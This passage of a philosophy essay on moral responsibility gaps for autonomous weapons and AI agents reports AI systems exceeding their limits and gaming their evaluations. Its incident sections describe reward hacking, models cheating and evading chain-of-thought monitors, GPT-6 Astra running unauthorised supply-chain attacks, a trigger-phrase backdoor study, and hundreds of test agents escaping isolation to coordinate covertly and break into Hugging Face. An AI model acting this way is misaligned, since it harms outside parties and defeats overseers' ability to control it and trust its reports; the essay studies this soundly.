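Sparrow argues that the humans are not responsible because the machine is too autonomous, and that the machine is not responsible because it is not a full moral agent. He uses child soldiers to show that both claims can be true. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, and the adults who gave the orders do not control them. But the child does not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it.

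He therefore describes a scale of autonomy with a middle region whose edges are fuzzy. Things like artillery shells fall below this region. They contribute causally to a death, but the people who used them are responsible for it. Mature adults are above the region and answer for themselves. Beings in the middle have ends of their own, so we can no longer attribute their acts to whoever set them in motion, but they are not developed enough as moral agents to be fully responsible. He thinks machines could easily become autonomous enough to enter this region, but finds it difficult to imagine them becoming fully responsible.

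Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, denies that there is any middle case. On his view, either a weapon is a real autonomous decision-maker and is responsible for its decisions, or it is not and responsibility falls on the people who design and use it. But the ten-year-olds who killed James Bulger made a real decision and were not fully responsible for it. Robillard might reply that machines can never be even limited agents like these, since he thinks they will never be conscious. That would be a separate argument about machines, and his either/or does not establish its conclusion.

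Simpson and Müller accept the middle region but deny that it relieves an army of responsibility. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants clearly responsible for the killings. Unjust killing was one of Kony's aims, but they think he would be responsible even if it weren't, because it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to anybody who lacks the skill or moral understanding to use it. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if she crashes, even if she was nearly good enough.

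This works for weapons that are not ready, but less well for a machine that has passed every reasonable test, because deploying it may not be negligent. A learner who passes her driving test becomes responsible for her own driving, but a machine does not become responsible by passing its tests. This leaves a responsibility gap when everyone has been careful, which is the case Sparrow had in mind when he set negligence aside.

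Military law may seem to fill this gap, because it holds commanders responsible for what they should have known. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who murdered a family of four after telling a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors share the blame because they let him keep serving. Schieman would treat machines of uncertain moral ability as the law treats teenagers, giving them less freedom than they seem able to handle. The US Navy already does something similar with its Aegis air-defence system, which can fire without human approval but generally does so only as a last resort against close threats.

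Green's commanders had plenty of warning, though. The difficult case is a machine that commits a crime without warning. Schieman accepts that blaming the officer may then be unfair and replies, "so much the worse for fairness". Sparrow can agree that an army could adopt this rule and still object that it would punish officers for things they could not control. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) avoids the unfairness by tracing any accountability gap to a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. This would settle the matter if every crime by a machine followed from such a choice, but a machine might commit a crime even when the institution had been careful.

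### From the gap to a prohibition

To conclude that armies must not use these weapons, Sparrow needs a further premise about *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs how armies may fight. The premise is that war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks respect requires this even towards enemies, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them as vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds the practical reason that nobody could prosecute war crimes if nobody were responsible for them.

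The premise allows for accidents, since it rules out a weapon only if the weapon's nature makes it typically impossible to justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. In the middle region, no one could justly be held responsible for any killing the machine chose to carry out, including killings the laws of war permit. Armies could still use the weapon and punish the officer for its crimes, but that would be unjust to the officer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officers who send them.

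The reasons for the premise do not all support it equally. Prosecution requires somebody to be blameworthy, but the relatives are mostly owed an answer. An officer who is not blameworthy can still give them one, though she could not always explain why the weapon chose these soldiers. The premise is therefore most plausible as a demand for answerability, but ruling out the candidates mainly shows that none of them is blameworthy.

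Sparrow's remarks about weapons of mass destruction raise another difficulty. He says we hold the person who uses such a weapon responsible for all the deaths because she should expect civilians to die and because nobody else is a plausible candidate for responsibility. He thinks neither reason may apply to an autonomous weapon. But he has argued that the machine is not a suitable candidate, and an officer who knows his argument should expect that it may choose to kill the wrong people. If his conclusion is correct, she also does wrong by deploying it. Even if she is not to blame for the particular decision to bomb prisoners, she is to blame for knowingly leaving that decision to a machine that could not be held responsible for it.

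### Whether a tolerated failure rate closes the gap

Another reply from Simpson and Müller concerns engineered systems in general. Every such system has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have given its value, its cost and who bears the risk. A bridge might have to carry five-ton vehicles for a hundred years and withstand a moderate earthquake. If it collapses under those conditions, someone has failed, whether the engineer, the inspector or another person. But if a once-in-three-hundred-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody has failed, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere.

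Some systems can be judged only over many uses. Suppose a safety standard allows an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets this standard. If it does, the company may owe him compensation, but nobody is blameworthy for selling it. Similarly, it might be permissible to use a robot that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. Its use would infringe the dead civilians' rights but not violate them, in the sense that Portmore borrows from Thomson. So Simpson and Müller accept a gap in blameworthiness but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible.

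The argument then depends on how many such deaths are morally permissible. They reject simply minimising deaths as the standard, because just war theory does not permit sacrificing some people's safety to save other people's lives. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect forty deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving twenty expected deaths. Another leaves only eleven, but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. The second policy saves more lives but still seems unfair to the million.

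Robots protect one side's soldiers while exposing the other side's civilians to a new danger, which might seem unfair in the same way. Simpson and Müller answer that we should compare this danger with the danger human soldiers pose. If civilians are safer facing robots, nobody is worse off, even though the soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller therefore require that robots pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and as little as technology allows.

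In his 2016 paper, Sparrow rejects this kind of comparison. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that others kill three. Civilians who prefer robots to badly trained soldiers may also have no real choice, because the same army threatens them with both. This second objection is strongest when the army has no right to be there. If its war is just and it would otherwise have sent human soldiers, the comparison seems fairer.

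Even with a fair comparison, the tolerance level does not answer the case of the surrendering soldiers. Simpson and Müller introduce it for systems less autonomous than the ones in that case, and they suggest drawing the line at whether a system can decide on its own ends. For systems that can, they rely on the argument from negligence. This restriction is sensible because a deliberate choice is not obviously a malfunction. An army could record how often its machines choose to bomb prisoners, just as it can record how often its soldiers commit murder, but each murder still has a culprit even when the murder rate is low. The rate can help us decide whether deployment is permissible, but not who is responsible for the machine's choice.

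But if the aircraft was only weighing factors its makers had programmed, it falls below the threshold for autonomy, and the tolerance level applies. The bombing is then a system failure, even if it looks deliberate, and we can ask whether the makers should have prevented it.

### The argument outside war

Sparrow's reasons for ruling out each candidate for responsibility do not depend on war. In the pharmacy, the designers correspond to the programmer and the hospital to the officer, and the agent is no easier to punish than the aircraft. If the agent belongs in the middle region, nobody is to blame for its decision to use the sixth patient's dose as bait.

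The prohibition does not extend so easily to other technologies. A rule against every technology that can cause deaths for which nobody is blameworthy would also forbid bridges and anti-malarial drugs. Schieman warns that if worries about responsibility rule out robotic weapons, they should also rule out automating more mundane functions. Sparrow can reply that his premise concerns the deliberate killing of enemies, and a hospital does not set out to kill anyone. But his reasons for the premise do not apply only to enemies. The agent saved other patients by using something the sixth patient needed to live, so her death was not a side effect, and her family has as strong a claim to an explanation as a soldier's family.

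A narrower premise might therefore extend to civilian systems that decide whose life to put at risk. In *Autonomous Killer Drones*, Mukerji (2016) proposes a principle of roughly this kind, that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. He rejects Sparrow's argument but uses this principle to defend the same conclusion. Under the principle, the hospital would be wrong to let the agent decide which patient's dose to risk, however well it usually decided. This may forbid too much, since even routine decisions about which ward gets a drug first can be morally significant. An advantage of the principle is that it directs attention to the decision to delegate, which people control.

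The difference between Matthias and Sparrow matters for the constraint against taking the dose. A designer who could not have predicted the death may be like the nurse with the mislabelled bottle, who infringes the constraint blamelessly. Sparrow's claim about authorship calls into question whether the designer infringes it at all. When a grown man kills someone, his parents have not killed anyone, even blamelessly. If the agent's act were its own in the same way, the designer would not have taken the dose.

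The pharmacy agent, as described, does not seem autonomous enough for Sparrow's argument to apply. It was protecting medicine, as the hospital wanted, and it learned a new way to do so. The argument would be stronger if months of work had given the agent a goal of its own, such as keeping its theft figures low whatever happened to the patients. Even then, the designers might have chosen the figures it learned to keep low.

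## How far developers can predict and steer learned behaviour

Matthias's argument depends on the premise that designers can neither predict nor prevent what a machine learns, and Sparrow relies on the same premise when he clears the programmers of responsibility. Both wrote long before today's AI agents, most of which run on large language models, programs that produce text and can use it to operate other software. Developers understand these models poorly in some ways, but they have forms of control that Matthias did not describe.

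### How training shapes a language model

A large language model consists mostly of billions of numerical weights. In pre-training, developers train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The model learns patterns about subjects such as medicine and theft because they help it predict the text, without anyone writing rules about those subjects.

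Fine-tuning repeats this kind of adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, the trial and error that Matthias described, in which a scorer rates the model's attempts at tasks. Most reinforcement learning now happens before release, in environments the developer builds.

Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, but the scorer may not measure everything developers care about. A system can therefore earn a good score by doing something they did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. This scored well, so training strengthened the behaviour, and the developers discovered it only when they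 went back through the records.

### What changes after release

Unlike Matthias's machines, most deployed language models do not keep learning in use, because their weights stay fixed after release. Within a task, the model responds to the text it has received, including its instructions and the results of its own earlier steps. Nothing carries over to the next task unless other software saves that text. Designers can therefore test the finished version as often as their resources allow.

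Agents with a memory partly fit Matthias's description of machines that keep learning during use. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents with long-term notes, daily logs and files of operating instructions that they could edit. Software fed the instructions back to the model at every turn, so an agent could change its later behaviour by editing them, without any change to its weights. The company influenced the agent's behaviour by training the model, and the owner did so through the instruction files and permissions.

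If the pharmacy agent is of this kind, what it learned from months of dealing with local thieves may be stored in a file in plain English. A pharmacist could read the file and delete a bad lesson, much as Matthias's programmer could correct a bad rule in an expert system. But she could not tell from the file how the model would later act on it.

The weights are much harder to read. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) traced some of the internal steps a model took to plan a rhyme or add two numbers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is progress since 2004, but designers still have to run a model to find out most of what it will do.

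### Type and token foresight

Testing can tell designers how often something goes wrong without telling them when it will. Suppose the pharmacy agent has a chance *p* of misbehaving in each decision, it makes *N* decisions, and the decisions are independent of one another. The chance that it never misbehaves is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the probability *p* of a bad decision is one in a million, the number of decisions *N* is five million, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one bad decision is about 99.3 percent, and the designers should expect about five. They have type foresight, because they can predict that bad decisions will almost certainly occur, but they lack token foresight, because each particular decision still has only a one-in-a-million chance of being bad.

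Such a low rate is difficult to measure. A test of 10,000 decisions would have only about a one in a hundred chance of catching this agent misbehaving. If the agent passed without a fault, the designers could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about three in ten thousand, which would still allow 1,500 failures in five million decisions. They would need about three million decisions without a fault to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million.

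The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when thieves threaten a drug that is already scarce, and one hospital in ten ever faces this. Each such hospital would see fifty cases and the others none, so the average is still one in a million. A hospital that buys the agent would then have about a 10 percent chance of seeing any misbehaviour, rather than the 99.3 percent calculated under independence. A designer who sells it to a hundred hospitals can still be practically certain that some of them will see misbehaviour. The designer can therefore have type foresight about harms that each customer could reasonably consider unlikely.

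A "type" of harm can be broad or narrow. The pharmacy's designers may know that agents sometimes break rules to reach their goals. They may be less sure that this one will withhold medicine, and they may never have imagined a patient's dose being used as bait. A figure for *p* is therefore meaningful only once somebody has decided what to count. Evidence bears on how broad the designers' foresight was, but whether foresight of a broad type is enough for blame is a moral question.

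### A result that researchers did not expect

The best evidence for Matthias's side comes from a fine-tuning experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. None of the examples said anything about ethics or the treatment of people.

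The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. For instance, it praised violent dictators or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

Models trained on secure code did not turn hostile, and neither did models trained on the flawed code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code was not enough by itself to make a model hostile. One plausible explanation is that the hostile models learned to act like the sort of assistant who would secretly sabotage a user's work.

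Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, some real and some invented, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real ones highly surprising. This is better evidence than researchers saying afterwards that they were surprised. It also shows that the experts had not expected this type of harm at all, beyond being unable to guess which question would produce a hostile answer.

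In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but seemed normal otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have run many tests without finding the problem.

But developers can learn to anticipate surprises of this kind. Within months, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of internal activity that helps to predict the effect, and showed that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removes it. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Ignorance was a good excuse for a developer who produced the effect by accident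 in 2024, but it is a weaker one now that researchers have published warnings.

### What tests before release reveal

Developers publish much of what they know about a new model in a system card, which describes its tests and known faults. Outside bodies also test some models. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or forbidden action a model takes to achieve its task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted it in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

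AISI also tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. It gave the model a security task in a simulated network to see whether it would attack software outside the task's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

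We cannot infer from these figures how often a customer's copy will attack somebody. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, and the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Astra often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes proceeded as if this were approval. Still, people outside the company were able to name a specific kind of misconduct and measure it before release.

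Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that, in its own tests of the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. So Astra looks much safer than Sol in one test and much more dangerous in the other. The tests measured different things in different settings, and both results may be correct, but a designer who had seen only one of them would have been badly wrong about the other setting. OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

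Test results can also lead a developer to withhold a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The explanation comes mainly from OpenAI. If it is accurate, the company recognised a learned tendency before release and withheld the model, although it could not have identified any particular customer the model would have harmed.

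Developers' ability to predict learned behaviour may be getting weaker. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and was better, in some tests, at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. A test is less informative about ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart. AISI's tests also drew on earlier incidents, so they covered failures that somebody had already seen. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

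Predictions of what models can do have also failed recently. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all twelve attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was slightly less wrong than this suggests, because a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Still, designers choose precautions to suit the abilities they expect, so if they underestimate those abilities, the precautions may fail even when they have correctly predicted how the model will try to behave.

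### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability, so it had switched off some safeguards that customers' versions have. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

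The trouble had been building for two months. This chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents with tasks they could not complete tried to get around the limits on internet access, and began leaving notes for one another on a shared service for software packages | OpenAI mentions no response at the time |
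| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the shared service | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | During a hacking test, agents gained administrator powers over the service | An alarm led responders to the test and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service crash | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the routes they had found; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
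| 8–13 July | Agents found a new way out and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day |

By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take over part of the company's infrastructure. Reward hacking in general had been known for a decade, and AISI's list of publications shows that it had published a benchmark for escapes from isolated test environments in March. OpenAI had therefore foreseen escapes as a type of behaviour, or at least had the information it needed to do so.

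The evidence was scattered, however. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see its significance, although an internal team had seen it in use in May and responders had come across it in June. This is the problem of many hands applied to knowledge, since no single person may have known enough to expect the attack, even though the company's staff and records together contained most of the warning signs.

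Staff at OpenAI seem to have been unaware of other problems too. The agents escaped in July through a flaw in the shared service that neither OpenAI nor its supplier had discovered. The company reviewed its training records only after the attack, and found that agents had become more inclined to probe their surroundings as training went on. The review also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level while serious cases rose sharply, so an engineer who watched only the overall rate would have seen nothing alarming.

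The agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face are disputed. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR found that many of them could already produce the required answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. OpenAI's staff could hardly have been expected to predict the agents' behaviour in that detail when investigators with over a thousand transcripts cannot quite agree on the reasons for it.

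The chronology of the missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own account, which METR's inquiry cannot confirm. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The earlier training incidents were outside their remit. Still, a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

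### Which precautions were missing

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the presence of impossible tasks in the test. But no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks had also set off the trouble in May. OpenAI rightly points out that training on this scale makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. That also means it was normal for agents to face impossible tasks, and the company could have planned for this.

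OpenAI's changes since then give a good idea of what was missing. Many agents had used the same login for the shared service, and breaking into that service gave them a path to the outside. The company now runs risky tests behind two independent layers of network isolation. Its automatic monitoring of agents' chains of thought had focused on its staff's use of coding agents, and it is extending this monitoring to training and testing. Staff must now pause an activity if they cannot show within thirty minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the test that set off the alarm on 27 June.

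Some of the steering tools already existed. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. These results call for some caution because OpenAI designed the experiments around a failure it had already seen. OpenAI also had a good reason to leave safeguards out, since it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. But leaving them out made it much more important to isolate the test environment, and OpenAI's staff had already seen that isolation fail.

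None of these precautions required anyone to foresee that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight, and a large company's monitoring tools produce many alarms that turn out not to matter. These difficulties excuse the team that saw forbidden internet access in May more than they excuse the people who restarted the tests two days after finding an administrator-level takeover.

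Informed people still disagree about how surprising such incidents are. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack surprised her. The programmer Simon Willison found another case from that summer "entirely unsurprising". In that case, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations after AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their filters. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told those agents what they could and could not do on the open internet. The two reactions are compatible, because it was predictable that capable agents would act without authorisation when they had the means and few limits, but much less predictable that hundreds of them would organise a joint attack lasting several days.

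### Where the agents' goals came from

The incident also bears on Sparrow's claim that a machine's act can be its own. The agents pursued a passing score, which was the goal OpenAI had set them, and OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating and unauthorised cooperation in earlier runs. This looks more like the bombing by an aircraft whose makers forgot to make it take surrender into account than like a crime committed by a grown child.

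One of METR's findings fits Sparrow's picture better. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results might help other agents, although nobody had given them the good of the group as a goal. Some of these agents already expected to fail, however. OpenAI thinks this cooperation spread from training in which agents used an official tool to work together. That explanation is still a conjecture, whereas OpenAI can point to episodes in which training rewarded the cheating. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly.

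## Arguments that no responsibility gap exists

Some philosophers trace blame for a harm back to a choice that somebody made earlier. If they can always find a blameworthy choice, learning machines create no responsibility gap. Others argue that machines act under human direction, that responsibility is more than blame, or that the idea of a gap is confused.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

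We blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian even if he could not have braked in time, because he could have made sure while sober that he would not drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this indirect blame and extend it to cases in which one person's fault leads to harm by another agent, as when someone sabotages a car that somebody else then crashes. In another of their examples, safety officers and managers at a factory neglect crucial safety measures, and a machine injures a worker. The staff who run the machine have an excuse, because safety measures were not their job, so the blame goes to the people who should have provided them, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call "enablers". The enablers of a self-driving car include its designers, and if it crashes because of their negligence, they are indirectly to blame.

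*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses tracing to argue against Matthias and Sparrow. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that people can be responsible for things they cannot control. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon does not know which accident will happen, but she knows what kinds can happen and freely chooses to take the risk, which on this view is enough to make her responsible.

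However, knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Every driver knows that she might hit a cyclist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes, and who is not to blame because she was not careless. Or suppose that the driver with epilepsy has gone ten years without a seizure and that his doctor has cleared him to drive. He knows that a seizure is possible, but it would be harsh to blame him for one. The chapter's driver seems blameworthy because we imagine that his risk was too high.

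Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, make a similar objection. A traveller who knows that criminals may mug him is not responsible if they do. This example is weaker than the sober driver, since the traveller is the victim and the muggers are obvious culprits. A possible reply is that the chapter uses "responsible" to mean only being a suitable candidate for punishment, whether or not punishment follows. But the driver whose doctor cleared him does not seem to be a suitable candidate.

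Tracing therefore requires an earlier choice that the person controlled and that was wrong or careless, given what she knew or should have known. The harm must also result from whatever made the choice careless. If a child runs into the road so suddenly that even a sober driver could not have stopped, a drunk driver who hits the child is to blame for driving drunk, but arguably not for the child's death.

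With AI systems, it may be impossible to establish this last link for any one victim. Suppose proper testing would have reduced the pharmacy agent's rate of fatal errors to one in a million decisions, but its designers skip the tests and release it with a rate of three in a million. Over five million decisions, we should expect fifteen deaths instead of five. The designers' carelessness accounts for about ten of them, but nobody can tell which ten, and each family knows only that there is a two-in-three chance better testing would have prevented their relative's death. The designers are clearly blameworthy for what they did, so this is not a true responsibility gap, but we may never know whether they are blameworthy for a particular death.

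### Whether the machine's choice breaks the chain

Tracing also assumes that nothing between the designers' choice and the harm takes the blame away from them, as another person's decision often does. In *Responsible AI?*, Köhler (2020) gives an example in which Smith hires Jones to service his car. Jones doesn't do it, a fault goes unnoticed, and Jones is responsible instead of Smith. Köhler attributes this to Jones being strongly autonomous, meaning that he chooses his own objectives as well as the means to them.

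Köhler compares machines to dogs, which are only weakly autonomous. If Jackson orders his dog to destroy a neighbour's furniture, the dog decides how to tear it up, but Jackson chose the objective and is responsible for the damage. People also give machines their tasks, so Köhler thinks that a machine's decisions about how to carry out a task do not relieve its users, designers or manufacturers of responsibility.

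This is a good answer to Sparrow as long as a machine's goals come from people, as they seem to have in the Hugging Face attack. But Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed, whereas the pharmacy's designers did not want anyone to die. A closer comparison would be Jackson sending a gentle, well-trained dog to fetch the newspaper and the dog biting a child on the way. Jackson could not shift blame onto the dog, but he may not be to blame at all. Köhler's argument therefore removes the designers' excuse that the machine made the decision, but not their excuse that they could not have known. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Köhler regards the hard cases as accidents.

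Tracing doesn't make designers responsible if they took every reasonable precaution, because they made no careless choice that the harm could be traced to. The Cambridge chapter accepts this and says there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. A designer can arguably release an agent with unknown faults without being careless, though a critic could deny this. Every new drug may have unknown side effects, and we don't think selling one is always careless.

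### Machines under human direction

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, looks at what people and machines do together instead of searching for an earlier fault. He starts from two crashes in 2016. In one, a Google self-driving car hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. In the other, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a truck and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

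Nyholm distinguishes agents by what they can do. A very simple agent pursues a goal and responds to its surroundings, while more advanced agents also follow rules or defer to an authority that can stop them. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and either defend itself or change. Self-driving cars follow traffic rules, and people can stop or update them, but they cannot discuss their reasons. Nyholm concludes that they are supervised agents, not responsible ones.

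Nyholm compares automated cars and military robots to small children. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and supervises her, they are collaborating, even if she does most of the work. When an adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. Nyholm thinks people collaborate with these machines in a similar way, so somebody is responsible and we only have to work out who. He suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who broadly understands how it works.

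Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that sharing responsibility across a group can make a member responsible for harm that she neither intended nor caused through carelessness. Nyholm's questions pick out particular people, but the objection applies to his approach too. The adult in the bank robbery wanted the crime to happen, whereas a parent whose child suddenly throws a stone at a passer-by while raking leaves is not to blame unless he should have expected it. Engineers who can update a car after a crash have a duty to prevent the next one, but that does not make them blameworthy for the crash that already happened.

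Nyholm accepts that there may be real gaps if people lose control of machines and can no longer stop them. He concentrates on cars and robots that people can control, but language-model agents have made loss of control a more pressing possibility. Judging by his questions, OpenAI seems responsible for the Hugging Face attack, since it set the agents' goal and could have shut them down. But OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so nobody was effectively supervising the agents. To blame the company, we have to ask whether it was careless in losing control, which is a question about tracing.

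AI agents can now also direct people by hiring them through online labour platforms. One platform, RentAHuman, lets agents pay people to take photographs or attend meetings. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a scenario in which a user gives an agent a legal goal, but the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. The people it hires may not know that they are taking part in a crime. If they do not know, neither they nor the user has criminal intent, and the law does not recognise intent in an AI system, so Krook sees a responsibility gap in criminal law.

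A gap in criminal law need not be a gap in blameworthiness. Serious crimes often require intent, but a user who gives an agent a credit card and careless instructions can be morally to blame without intending a crime. Krook explains the gap partly by saying that developers cannot be responsible because they cannot predict what an agent will do. But they could still be responsible if they were careless about a type of harm they could predict.

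An article on AIhub warns that blaming a failure on a system's autonomy draws attention away from human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment. This supports Nyholm's approach. But the article also points out that autonomous systems act faster than people can intervene, so it is less realistic to describe people as supervising each action.

Some philosophers hold military commanders responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons by setting a weaker standard of control. By this standard, a commander controls whether civilians die if, in all relevantly similar situations, they die when she sends a weapon and live when she does not, even if she does not control how the weapon chooses its targets. This works for a weapon that reliably kills civilians, but not for a rare failure. If an agent misbehaves once in a million decisions, releasing it almost never harms a particular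 patient, so its designers do not control in this sense whether that patient is harmed. Over five million decisions, they do control whether *some* patient is harmed, since this is almost certain if they release the agent and impossible if they don't. But highway engineers have the same control over whether anyone will ever die on a new road, and we do not blame them for every death on a well-built one.

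The law of war seems to require something similar. According to *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, commanders must reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, and the ethical problem with AI is that it may be too unpredictable for them to do so. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that without meaningful human control it is unclear who is responsible. But this may only mean that we are unsure which officer is to blame.

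### Responsibility without blame

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that participants in the debate understand responsibility too narrowly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap, an assumption shared by pessimists who want to stop using autonomous systems and optimists who want to bridge the gap. Following David Shoemaker, he distinguishes answerability from attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses her character or commitments, and she is accountable for it if we can fairly respond with anger or sanctions.

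Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology and can even include the machine. In a related paper that Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke quote, he says artificial agents "can and should suffer the consequences" of harmful behaviour and might learn from them.

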